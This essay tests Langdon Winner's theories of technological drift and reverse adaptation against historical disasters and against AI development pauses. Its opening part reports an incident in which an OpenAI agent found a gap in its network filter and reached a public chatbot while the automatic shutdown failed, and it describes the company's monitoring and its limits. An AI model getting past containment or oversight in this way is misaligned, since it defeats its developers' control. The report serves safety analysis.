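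Until then, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models used tools. This added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The system was supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff couldn't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they were expected to stop the work. Part of the monitoring relies on the reasoning that models write out as they work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what a model is doing, a risk that Pachocki acknowledged.

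The new arrangements were tested on September 20, when an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filter and contacted a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

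OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with all tool use by those models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Work resumed on October 1, but OpenAI abandoned the training run involved and planned to start a new one.

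The company also changed its rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any leading reinforcement learning run. It acknowledged that documentation as rigorous as that in aviation or nuclear power was still a goal. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, training ran without live internet access, and a central system could halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is much faster than two and a half hours, but it doesn't include the time before someone or something gives the order.

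In both cases an accident exposed the fault, and the pause gave engineers time to fix it. This is closer to grounding a type of aircraft after a crash than to Winner's experiment, and is the opposite of refusing to repair. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and whether it had met its own conditions for restarting. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to "hit pause" again.

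### If rivals keep going

The usual objection to a pause is that competitors will carry on, as they did in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first.

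Yet on November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and was not responding to an incident. Amodei called the delay very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put their lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Six weeks is 23 percent of a six-month lead and 12 percent of a twelve-month one, assuming Chinese developers keep working and the finished model is delayed by the same six weeks. A company could accept such a delay once or twice, but hardly every few months.

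Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to restrain China. He is less convinced by Amodei's "Race to the Top", the theory that a leading company can get its rivals to copy its safety practices. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz replies that a leading company also makes everyone else race faster, which Amodei admits.

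Anthropic's delay came about three months after OpenAI's first announcement, but the companies had different reasons, and one delay is too little evidence to tell whether rivals eventually follow. An enforceable agreement would be more reliable than relying on rivals to follow, as the game between two developers illustrates.

Rivals matter much less to most people who might try Winner's experiment. A school that gives up AI for two weeks loses very little to a nearby school. A software company would lose more, and a security team would lose even more.

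### Learning during a pause

Critics also object that developers learn nothing during a pause, because some dangers appear only when they build and test more capable models. This is partly true, since nobody could have measured Astra's skill at cyberattacks before Astra existed. But developers can still learn plenty about existing models while they pause making larger ones. In August, OpenAI's researchers ran smaller training jobs to see how the models behaved, and when they moved work onto more secure systems, they moved safety research first.

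What people do during a pause matters more than its length. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, which a fixed delay does not ensure. Under a new policy, Anthropic will wait a fixed 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, notes that Amodei had earlier called for 60 days and conceded that 14 was much shorter. Two weeks could be enough to find an obvious fault if someone is looking for one, but probably not a subtle one.

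Conditions for restarting are better than fixed dates, but they can be too strict or too lax. The 2025 statement's condition is so demanding that the ban might never end, which some of its supporters would welcome. A developer that judges its own safeguards may restart too soon, because it wants to find them adequate. An outside evaluator could help if the developer has to wait for the evaluator's decision.

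A pause in development could also include a small version of Winner's experiment. Because OpenAI's September pause covered all tool use by its most capable models, some of its researchers presumably had to work without their best AI agents for several days. If they had kept notes on which tasks stalled, which went better than expected and what they missed, OpenAI would have learned about its dependence on AI as well as its network filter.

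## Did these mechanisms cause catastrophes or costly mistakes?

Pauses have drawbacks, so how long a pause is worth accepting depends on how bad the harm might otherwise be. Winner's mechanisms have done damage. Many Skolt families lost their herds because of snowmobiles, and American utilities lost billions on nuclear plants they canceled. But people who call for a halt to superintelligence fear much worse harm.

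A million deaths is a reasonable threshold for a catastrophe. Any threshold is arbitrary, but choosing one in advance makes it harder to stretch the word to fit a favorite case. Deaths count equally whether they occur over fifty years or in a single summer.

The mechanism must also have made a difference, because drift and the other mechanisms are so common that traces of them appear in almost any disaster. A stricter test is whether at least a million fewer people would have died if the mechanism had been absent and everything else had been the same. Several causes can pass this test at once, just as removing either the match or the dry wood would prevent a fire.

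### Lead, asbestos and the ozone layer

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Leaded gasoline went on sale in 1923, and the next year five workers who made the additive at a New Jersey refinery died. The US Surgeon General called a conference in 1925, where several doctors warned that exhaust fumes might slowly poison the public. A committee then found no good grounds for a ban but recommended further research, and the industry paid for most of it over the next forty years.

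In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural. Regulators began to reduce the lead in gasoline in the 1970s, and the average American's blood lead fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021.

*Trends in global burden of diseases attributable to lead exposure* estimates that lead from all sources caused 0.53 million deaths in 1990 and 0.90 million in 2019. Deaths rose because the world's population grew and aged, even though the age-adjusted death rate fell by about a fifth. If the rise was steady, the total for the three decades is about 21 million. Paint, pipes, batteries and smelters also expose people to lead, but gasoline would pass the threshold if it caused only one in twenty of these deaths. It very probably caused at least that many,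 because lead stays in the body for decades and gasoline was once a major source. The total may also be too low, since *Global burden of cardiovascular disease attributable to lead exposure* reports that the latest estimates are substantially higher.

Leaded gasoline was therefore a catastrophe, but drift was only part of the cause. Officials considered the danger in 1925 and allowed sales to continue, and the manufacturers defended a profitable product. Drift better explains what happened next, as each driver added a trace of lead to the air and no public agency had the job of measuring the total. The rapid fall in blood lead after 1976 suggests that earlier measurement and regulation could have saved many lives.

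Drift explains less of the harm from asbestos, because some manufacturers knew of the danger and hid it from their workers. In 1930 two British investigators reported that about a quarter of the asbestos workers they had examined had scarred lungs, and Britain began to regulate factory dust the next year. Yet world production kept rising until the late 1970s. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to asbestos exposure at work. Asbestos diseases often take decades to appear, so controls came late, as Collingridge would have expected.

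Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, are a much purer case. Midgley also helped to develop them, in 1928, as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases then used in refrigerators. Nobody at the time could have known that they would damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this in 1974. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and in 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

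Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. At first it required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and governments tightened it to a full phase-out as the evidence grew. Developing countries got more time and, later, money to help them switch. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which worked much like the penalty in the game between two AI developers. It helped that only a few companies made most of the chemicals and that they could sell substitutes.

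The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. So drift was leading to a catastrophe, and people stopped it 13 years after the first warning. No one has a reliable count of the deaths from the ozone thinning that did occur.

In all three cases the harm was physical and cumulative. Drift has killed the most people when it has spread a hazardous substance.

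### Quotas and famine in China

China's famine of 1959–61 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, according to estimates collected in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015). It happened during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialize the country rapidly. The government controlled all food, banned private stores of grain and private markets, and kept peasants from moving away.

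Officials set each region's grain quota in advance, based on past harvests. Local leaders also reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the central government later blamed them for the excessive quotas. In 1959 the harvest fell by about 15 percent per person.

Even so, Meng and colleagues calculate that the countryside as a whole kept enough grain that year to provide 2,329 calories per person per day, almost three times what people needed to survive. The famine therefore depended on how unevenly the grain was distributed. They also found that death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person.

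For example, suppose two regions have equal populations, and officials set quotas that should leave everyone with 200 kilograms of grain for the year. The harvest in both regions is then 30 percent smaller than expected.

| Kilograms of grain per person | Fertile region | Poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 250 |
| Quota | 200 | 50 |
| Actual harvest | 280 | 175 |
| Left after the quota | 80 | 125 |

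By the researchers' figures, a person needs about 82 kilograms of food a year to stay alive. The two regions together have enough for everyone, but people in the fertile region starve.

Meng and colleagues estimate that this rigid quota system explains 32 to 43 percent of the deaths. Even their lowest figures, 32 percent of 16.5 million deaths, give more than five million. They cite Kung and Chen, who earlier attributed about 16 percent of the deaths to political radicalism, which led some provincial leaders to take more grain.

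The quotas pass the test, but it is less clear that they were a case of reverse adaptation. Meng and colleagues measured what happened when quotas could not adjust to the harvest, but not whether officials had come to treat the quota as their purpose. They blame the inflexibility partly on the government's poor communications. The peasants' ends had not changed, because they still wanted to eat. Goal displacement among officials is a better description, and the false reports are a grim example of Campbell's law.

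Coercion is the main rival explanation, and the quotas could hardly have killed so many people without it. Peasants would have kept back some grain, bought more elsewhere or left if they had been free to. After the famine, the government kept much the same procurement system but cut its share of the harvest from almost 30 percent in 1960 to about 10 percent by 1965. China had no further famine, although harvests also never again fell as sharply as in 1959.

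The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside and importing more grain than it exported.

### The Space Shuttle

Winner used the space shuttle as an example of a system that needed a mission. He suggested that if a society thinks a system is important, and the system needs a new purpose to survive, that purpose will win support "regardless of its objective value".

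NASA's planners had justified the shuttle by predicting roughly 50 flights a year. It flew 135 times in thirty years and cost about $200 billion in 2010 prices, or $1.5 billion per flight. Fourteen astronauts died in the accidents of 1986 and 2003. The shuttle also launched and repaired the Hubble telescope and carried much of the International Space Station into orbit, though the station was intended partly to give the shuttle a destination.

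NASA was plainly looking for work, but others had their own reasons to support the shuttle. President Nixon approved it in January 1972, an election year, when aerospace jobs in California were at risk. The Air Force wanted a large cargo bay for its satellites. Nixon had already declined to back NASA's plans for a large space station and a trip to Mars, so Winner's hypothesis fails for much of what NASA wanted. Reverse adaptation probably influenced the shuttle, but the result was a costly mistake and nowhere near a catastrophe.

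### Railway timetables in 1914

Van Evera's *The Origins of the First World War, Part I* cites an estimate that the war killed about 26 million people, half of them civilians. The British historian A. J. P. Taylor made the best-known argument that technology forced the war on its participants. Derrick's *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* quotes his claim that it was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables".

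The argument has the form of Winner's imperative. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once. Under the Schlieffen Plan, it would defeat France quickly by going through Belgium while Russia was still assembling its army. The plan depended on a head start, which shrank every day that Russia prepared and Germany did not. The trains had to run exactly on schedule. A double railway line that carried 12 trains a day in 1870 could carry 60 by 1914, so changing the plan meant rescheduling the movements of millions of men.

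Van Evera explains that mobilization meant war for Germany because its plan called for an attack on Belgium immediately afterward. He also reports that some historians think the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not learn of this part of the plan until July 31, the day before Germany declared war on Russia. If so, Bethmann Hollweg had been negotiating without knowing how little time he had.

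But people had chosen the plan and could have kept others. The German general staff stopped updating its alternative, a campaign mainly against Russia, in 1913. On August 1, 1914, the Kaiser asked to send the army east instead, and his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him it was impossible. The general in charge of the army's railways later published a book arguing that it could have been done.

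Hamilton, in *War Planning*, also disputes that leaders were obeying a finished plan. He argues that a small group in each country decided on war, and that the plans were provisional and often muddled. Italy, for example, had promised to send an army to the Rhine to fight beside Germany, but its leaders declared neutrality.

In *New Light on 1914?*, Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) debate how far military preparations overrode diplomacy. The historian Marc Trachtenberg largely agrees that Russia's general mobilization cut short talks that might have led to a settlement. Early on July 30, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, had urged Austria-Hungary to accept a negotiated solution. But Trachtenberg warns against taking the argument too far, because governments became serious about a settlement when war was close. Bethmann changed course only after he learned that Russia had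 begun to mobilize.

This makes the counterfactual test hard to apply. Without the mobilizations there would have been more time to talk, but perhaps less reason to compromise. Trachtenberg also points out that Russia's leaders tried to keep their first preparations secret, which suggests they understood the risk. Two of his critics in the same debate, Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, blame Germany. Copeland thinks German leaders preferred a continental war to a settlement. If he is right, the timetables affected little besides when the war began.

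In *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, Stevenson (2016) examines the arms race before the First World War. He uses "technological imperative" differently from Winner, to mean that new weapons drive military spending, and finds that it explains little. Equipment probably took less than a quarter of the continental armies' budgets, and governments competed mainly to train more men and mobilize them faster. Winner also counted such techniques and organization as technology, so the finding does not refute his version.

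Stevenson's comparison of three arms races is more damaging. The races of 1866–70 and 1910–14 ended in war, but the race of 1887–93 ended in a fairly stable balance. The dangerous moment came when one side expected to lose its advantage. In 1914 German generals thought their army's position was strong but would weaken by 1917, partly because new railways would let Russia move its troops up to 30 percent faster. Stevenson concludes that the arms race was necessary for the war but not sufficient to cause it.

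Railways therefore affected both the pace of the crisis and Germany's fears about the future. Once several governments had accepted the risk of war, the timetables made a bad decision harder to reverse, but the evidence does not establish that they forced anyone to fight.

### The atomic bomb after Germany's defeat

The Manhattan Project began as a race with Germany but continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The bombs the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August had killed about 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of the year, which is below the threshold.

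The Manhattan Project had great momentum. It had cost nearly $2 billion, and in March 1945 James Byrnes, head of the government's war mobilization office, warned President Roosevelt that Congress would investigate relentlessly if it failed. But nothing in the factories or laboratories required anyone to drop a bomb. The bombing looks more like the result of an existing system taking on a new mission than of the technological imperative.

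The war with Japan is a strong rival explanation. American planners had discussed a Japanese target as early as 1943, and a government that expected a bloody invasion would hardly have abandoned a weapon that was almost ready. Some scientists proposed demonstrating the bomb on uninhabited land instead. Momentum may have made officials less willing to consider a demonstration, but it was probably not the main reason they went ahead.

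### The cases compared

| Case | Proposed mechanism | Harm | Main rival cause | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | Drift | Very probably over 1 million deaths | Companies protecting profits | Catastrophe, with drift probably a joint cause |
| Asbestos | Drift | Over 200,000 deaths a year | Concealment by companies | Catastrophe, with drift a lesser cause |
| CFCs | Drift | Deaths uncertain | None as strong | Catastrophe averted |
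| China's famine | Reverse adaptation | 16.5–45 million deaths | Political coercion | Catastrophe, with rigid quotas a joint cause |
| Space Shuttle | Reverse adaptation | 14 deaths and about $200 billion | Jobs and military demands | Costly mistake |
| First World War | Imperative | About 26 million deaths | Leaders' decisions | Catastrophe, but the imperative is unproven as its cause |
| Atomic bombings | Imperative | About 110,000–210,000 deaths | War with Japan | Below the threshold, and the mechanism probably made little difference |

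With a threshold of 100,000 deaths, the atomic bombings would count, but the conclusion about their cause would not change. At ten million, only the war, the famine and possibly leaded gasoline would count.

The table can't show how often the mechanisms lead to disaster, because it includes only famous disasters and one famous disappointment. Thousands of other innovations have had unchosen effects that were harmless or that nobody remembers.

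### Two readings for AI

No known harm from AI has killed close to a million people. Historically, the mechanisms have mostly caused slow or costly harm when they acted alone. They have killed on a large scale when they spread a hazardous substance or worked through a government that could use force.

The reassuring reading is that most AI drift will resemble the shuttle or the snowmobile more than the famine. Companies will waste money and people will lose skills, but somebody will notice in time to correct the problem. Large technology companies, for example, gave up ranking staff by token use within months. If so, the sensible policy would be to watch for dangerous combinations, such as a government that used AI to set quotas or ration food and punished people who contradicted its figures. That would repeat the worst features of the Great Leap Forward. Indians who lost their rations when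 Aadhaar failed to recognize them suffered a small version of this.

Harm can also escape attention because it is slow. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* cites an estimate that philanthropists spend 45 cents on reducing lead exposure for each year of healthy life lost to lead, about a hundredth of the figure for malaria and tuberculosis. A million deaths from AI could be just as hard to notice if they were spread over many countries and came from many small errors.

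The more worrying reading is that AI may itself be the hazard. Unlike lead, an AI system can find its way around a filter, as OpenAI's agent did in September 2026. A model skilled enough at cyberattacks or at designing pathogens could do great harm even if no poison or dictator were involved. AI might also leave governments less time to respond. They took 13 years to get from the first warning about CFCs to a treaty, while a leading AI developer may replace its best model within months.

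We also can't take much comfort from the fact that no technology has killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it if one had. If 100 worlds each adopted ten dangerous technologies, and each technology had a 1 percent chance of destroying its world, about 90 worlds would survive. If the chance were 10 percent, about 35 would survive. In both cases, every surviving historian would report that no technology had ever ended the world, so nobody could work out the true risk from their reports.

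Some philosophers would reply that survival is still evidence of low risk, because people who were alive before the dangerous technologies arrived were more likely to survive them if the risk was low. Similarly, someone who survives a game of Russian roulette has some reason to think the gun was empty. Even on this view, the evidence is weak, because survival in the earlier example is only about 2.6 times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one.

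Smaller disasters are more informative because people survive to record them. If technologies often came close to destroying humanity, the record would probably include many disasters that killed tens or hundreds of millions of people, but it doesn't. This offers some reassurance about technologies whose harm grows gradually, as it did with lead and CFCs, but much less about a technology that would do little damage until it did an enormous amount. The survivorship problem doesn't show that AI is such a technology, so finding out requires studying AI systems themselves, including accidents that do no lasting harm.

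## Can these claims be tested?

A skeptic could say that Winner's three mechanisms fit leaded gasoline, the Space Shuttle and the snowmobile only because they would fit anything. His defenders can call it drift when a technology does harm that nobody wanted, and luck when it does none. They can say that people who come to like what a technology offers have adapted their ends to it, and that people who resist haven't finished adapting. They can also count any purchase, from a tire to a power station, as something an earlier technology required.

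This is a complaint about falsifiability. In the 1930s the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" meets this standard, because one black swan would refute it. "Some swans are black" does not, because no number of white swans would refute it. It is still true, and one black swan proves it.

Some of Winner's claims, like the claim that black swans exist, can be proved by one example but not refuted by any number of contrary ones. He held that important kinds of technological change are not truly voluntary. The case of the Skolt herders may be enough to prove this, and a hundred voluntary changes would not refute it. But he also hypothesized that reverse adaptation becomes more important as large systems spread, which would be false if its importance stayed the same or fell.

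### The test Winner declined

Winner contrasted two pictures of technology. In the usual one, society chooses its ends and technical systems respond. In his own, the systems have requirements, and society must meet them or suffer the consequences. He suggested measuring how much of the US federal budget, or of annual consumer spending, fits each picture. He thought it important to find out which was closer to reality, but said this was not his present purpose and went on developing the theory.

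The measurement would have been difficult, because the same spending can fit both the usual picture and Winner's. If Congress spends $100 million on repairing highways, that fits the usual picture because drivers want to travel, and it fits Winner's because their cars need sound roads. Researchers would have to agree on a rule beforehand, such as checking who first asked for the money and whether anyone considered closing the road. Winner did at least name places where he expected to find traces of his mechanisms, including tax laws, subsidies, government contracts and safety regulations. These often leave a written record of the options that officials rejected.

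Winner was more confident that his account of technocracy could be tested. He wrote that it would be hard to reduce to precise measures but "could certainly be tested". By then, however, he had given technocracy his own definition, replacing the older idea of rule by experts, for which researchers had found only mixed evidence.

A theorist can defend a theory indefinitely by dropping whatever the evidence contradicts, so a revision of this kind is fair only if the new version also rules something out. Winner's revised version does, at least where it implies that no sensible official could have decided otherwise. That claim can be tested, and it failed at least once, when Seattle voted against the two nuclear plants.

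### Three kinds of determinism

The political scientist Bruce Bimber helped to sort out such claims in *Karl Marx and the Three Faces of Technological Determinism* (1990). He found that writers used "technological determinism" for three different ideas:

- Nomological determinism holds that the state of technology and the laws of nature allow society only one future.
- Normative determinism holds that people let efficiency and productivity take the place of ethical and political debate.
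- The unintended consequences view holds that technologies have effects that people can't foresee or control.

Bimber thought only the nomological claim should be called technological determinism. The normative claim is really about people's values, and unforeseen effects don't imply a fixed future.

Each claim needs different evidence. The snowmobile counts against nomological determinism, because it transformed herding in Finnish Lapland but not on the Russian tundra. To test the normative claim, a researcher could read a planning committee's minutes. If the members argued at length about whether a project was worth doing, and not just about its cost, the claim would be false of that committee. Testing for unintended consequences requires a record of what people expected before they adopted the technology.

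Winner's account of drift is mostly about unintended consequences, though his complaint that modern societies treat restraint as heresy is normative. Refuting nomological determinism therefore does not refute him. It is easy to confuse his account with determinism, as when Jedlička cites *Autonomous Technology* in describing determinism as the view that technology develops more or less by itself and overpowers society. Winner studied that view at length but preferred to speak of sleepwalking.

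### Why a benefit is not an explanation

A further difficulty is that Winner often supported reverse adaptation by pointing out that a system gained from a change. In a 1986 essay, *Further thoughts on Marxism, functionalism and game theory*, Elster criticized Marxists for explaining social arrangements in this way. An arrangement may benefit capitalists by accident, or a third factor may produce both. A war scare, for example, could lead Congress to order a new bomber and also make bombers more profitable to build, without any lobbying by the manufacturer.

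In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster complained that Marxists also chose whichever time period suited their argument. If a policy hurt capitalists now, Marxists could say it would serve capitalists later. A defender of Winner could similarly argue that Congress helped the aircraft industry in the long run by canceling the supersonic airliner, because the plane would have lost money. A fair test therefore has to specify in advance the period over which it counts gains and losses.

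The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended explanations by benefit, arguing that they can rest on a "consequence law", which states that whenever a change would have a certain effect, the change occurs. If the law held in enough cases, it would support the explanation even if nobody knew how the process worked. A consequence law for Winner might be that whenever a large organization needs a new mission to survive, it gets one. This law is easy to test and is false, since Boeing lost the supersonic airliner project.

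A weaker law might be that large organizations usually get their new missions. Testing it would require a list of organizations that had run out of work, including those that shrank or closed. Elster came to accept that consequence laws could work in principle, but he still thought researchers would do better to look for the mechanism, partly because there are often too few historical cases to establish a law.

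Winner's defenders can supply a mechanism by naming people, budgets and incentives. For the shuttle, they can point to the planners' flight forecasts and the aerospace jobs at risk in an election year. A historian can then ask whether Nixon relied on the forecasts, and whether he would have approved the shuttle without them.

This answers Elster, but it also makes Winner's account less distinctive. Once a historian has explained a decision by an official's career or a company's bribes, the needs of "the system" may add little to the explanation. They do add something if successive officials with different interests keep reaching the same decision.

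### Drift: warnings before and harm after

Winner claimed that people could have foreseen many of the harms of drift. Researchers can test this by collecting warnings recorded before a technology came into wide use and checking which harms followed.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) describes several cases that support Winner. When experts warned about leaded gasoline in 1925, an equally effective alcohol additive was already available. In the late 1960s and 1970s, water suppliers in New England installed more than 700 miles of pipe with a plastic lining that was made with the solvent perchlorethylene. In 1976 investigators found the solvent leaching into the drinking water. Doctors had once used it to treat hookworm, and the medical literature recorded side effects. But the early warnings did not cover cancer, which is now a major concern. Anyone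 scoring such cases has to decide beforehand whether a warning about one harm counts as a warning about another.

A collection of disasters is also little help in estimating how often warnings turn out to be wrong. In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Lessons from health hazards*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and scientists later had high confidence that the risk did not exist. Only four cases qualified: the American swine flu scare of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a corn disease called southern leaf blight. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled.

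Hansen and Tickner's count is not enough to support their conclusion that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. They left out alarms that led to no regulation, such as the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which led many British parents to refuse the vaccine. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of overregulation, but not in a test of whether warnings predict harm. They also classed acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged some sensitive mountain forests, although most forests were not known to have suffered. An exaggerated warning could still count as correct under this method.

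Unsettled cases can also change. Mobile phones were one, and a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found that they probably do not raise the risk of brain cancer.

What is missing is a comparison with harmless technologies. Suppose researchers follow 200 new technologies for thirty years, and 40 of them do serious harm. Here are two possible results:

| | Harmful technologies with a warning | Harmless technologies with a warning | Chance that a technology with a warning is harmful |
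|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings are informative | 30 of 40 | 40 of 160 | 43% |
| Warnings are uninformative | 30 of 40 | 120 of 160 | 20% |

A book about the 40 disasters would look the same in both cases, because three-quarters of them came with a warning. But in the second case a warning doesn't help predict harm, since 20 percent of the technologies with warnings were harmful, the same share as among all the technologies. That result would count heavily against Winner's claim that people could have foreseen the harm.

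Evidence that companies and governments usually acted on sound warnings before the harm spread would also count against drift itself, as would evidence that the technology's owners wanted the harmful result.

### Reverse adaptation: adopters and everyone else

If a tool changes people's goals, the goals should change after the tool arrives, and more among people who adopt it. Suppose two groups of colleges both give 50 percent of their marks for work that students do without AI. One group then introduces AI-assisted examinations. Four years later, that group gives 30 percent for unaided work, while the other gives 45 percent. The first group's figure fell by 20 points and the second's by 5, so the new examinations may account for the 15-point difference.

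Marks show only what colleges do. To learn what teachers value, researchers would also have to ask them whether a student who can't argue unaided has missed anything. Reverse adaptation would fail the test if both groups changed equally. It would also fail if the adopters had begun to cut unaided work before the AI arrived, because they would have chosen a tool to suit a goal they already had.

Elster's third factor can mislead researchers here too. A budget cut might lead a college both to buy AI and to stop assigning long essays. A better comparison would use a tool that colleges received for reasons outside their control, for example because a state bought it for only some of its colleges.

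The comparison can also hide a real effect. Skolt families who preferred skis had to change because their neighbors had bought snowmobiles. Similarly, colleges that rejected AI might give up unaided essays because employers no longer asked for the skill. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing regions that have little contact with each other.

### The imperative: forecasts and construction

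Checking a claim that a region needs ten new power stations requires knowing how much capacity the forecasters said was necessary, how much was built, and how well the service worked afterward.

The claim that forecast capacity is required can be tested when people build much less of it. If the service holds up, the claim fails, as the American electricity forecasts of 1974 did. If blackouts follow, the claim passes. If people build all the forecast capacity, the result is unclear, because plentiful supply can create the demand that seems to justify it.

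The test has to include prices, because a shortage may raise bills instead of causing blackouts. A family that turns down the heating because it can't afford the electricity is not getting good service.

### Separating Winner's mechanisms from profit and rivalry

Even a claim that passes its test gains little support if profit and rivalry predict the same result. Suppose a company keeps building data centers. It may be supplying users who already depend on it, expecting to make money, or trying to keep up with a competitor. If continued building is 80 percent likely under all three explanations, observing it favors none of them. But suppose the company keeps building after the data centers start to lose money. If that is only 20 percent likely under the profit explanation and still 80 percent likely under the other two, the evidence favors either one over profit by four to one.

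The useful cases are therefore those in which the explanations disagree:

| Situation | Profit | Rivalry | Winner's mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A practice stops paying | The company drops it | The company keeps it as long as its rivals do | People still value it (reverse adaptation) |
| An enforced rule limits all competitors equally | Companies resist if the rule costs them money | Companies welcome the rule | Existing services need the same supplies as before (imperative) |
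| A public agency with no competitors finishes its job | No reason to expand | No reason to expand | Managers look for a new mission (reverse adaptation) |

The token rankings at large technology companies belong in the first row, and their quick end supports the profit explanation. NASA after the Moon landings comes close to the third row and supports Winner's account, although managers who look for a new mission are also protecting their own jobs.

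The explanations can also be true at the same time. A company may build mainly for profit and still have customers who couldn't manage without its products, so the realistic aim is to find out how much each cause contributes.

### Predictions that could fail

Historians who test these claims on past cases already know the outcomes and may choose their cases and periods accordingly. Predictions avoid this problem if they include a date and a criterion for failure.

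Some scenarios about AI can be tested this way. Jedlička examines several in which people gradually lose control of society to AI systems. He objects that two of them include only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out public resistance. If voters, courts or strikers repeatedly reversed the adoption of AI, these scenarios would fail as forecasts. His own account may be more realistic, but it is harder to refute because it allows the path of AI to branch, reverse or change suddenly.

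The six predictions below use arbitrary thresholds, but anyone can check later whether they were met. If the predictions were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of coming true, the chance of all six coming true would be about 26 percent (0.8⁶). A single failure would therefore count against the claim in its row, not against everything Winner wrote.

| Claim | Prediction | Date | What would refute it |
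|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Take the harms from chatbots that researchers had warned of by the end of 2026 and later confirmed. Most will have gone at least two years after the warning without an effective remedy. | End of 2030 | Developers or regulators remedied most of them within two years |
| Drift without effective resistance | The share of companies using AI will not fall for two years running in any large economy | End of 2030 | It falls in at least one, because of new laws or public opposition |
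| Reverse adaptation in teaching | Colleges that introduce AI-assisted examinations by the end of 2027 will cut unaided work more than similar colleges that do not | End of 2031 | Both groups cut it equally, or the adopters started before the AI arrived |
| Reverse adaptation in science | Scientists who take up generative AI in 2027 will move toward topics with plentiful data more than similar scientists who do not | End of 2030 | Both groups move equally, or the adopters were already moving that way |
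| Imperative, as to the amount of power | American data centers will use at least 521 terawatt-hours a year, the low end of Berkeley Lab's range | 2030 | They use less, while use of AI keeps growing and its price does not rise sharply |
| Rivalry | No leading developer will delay its best model by more than three months for safety unless a rival does the same or a law requires it | End of 2027 | One developer does so alone |
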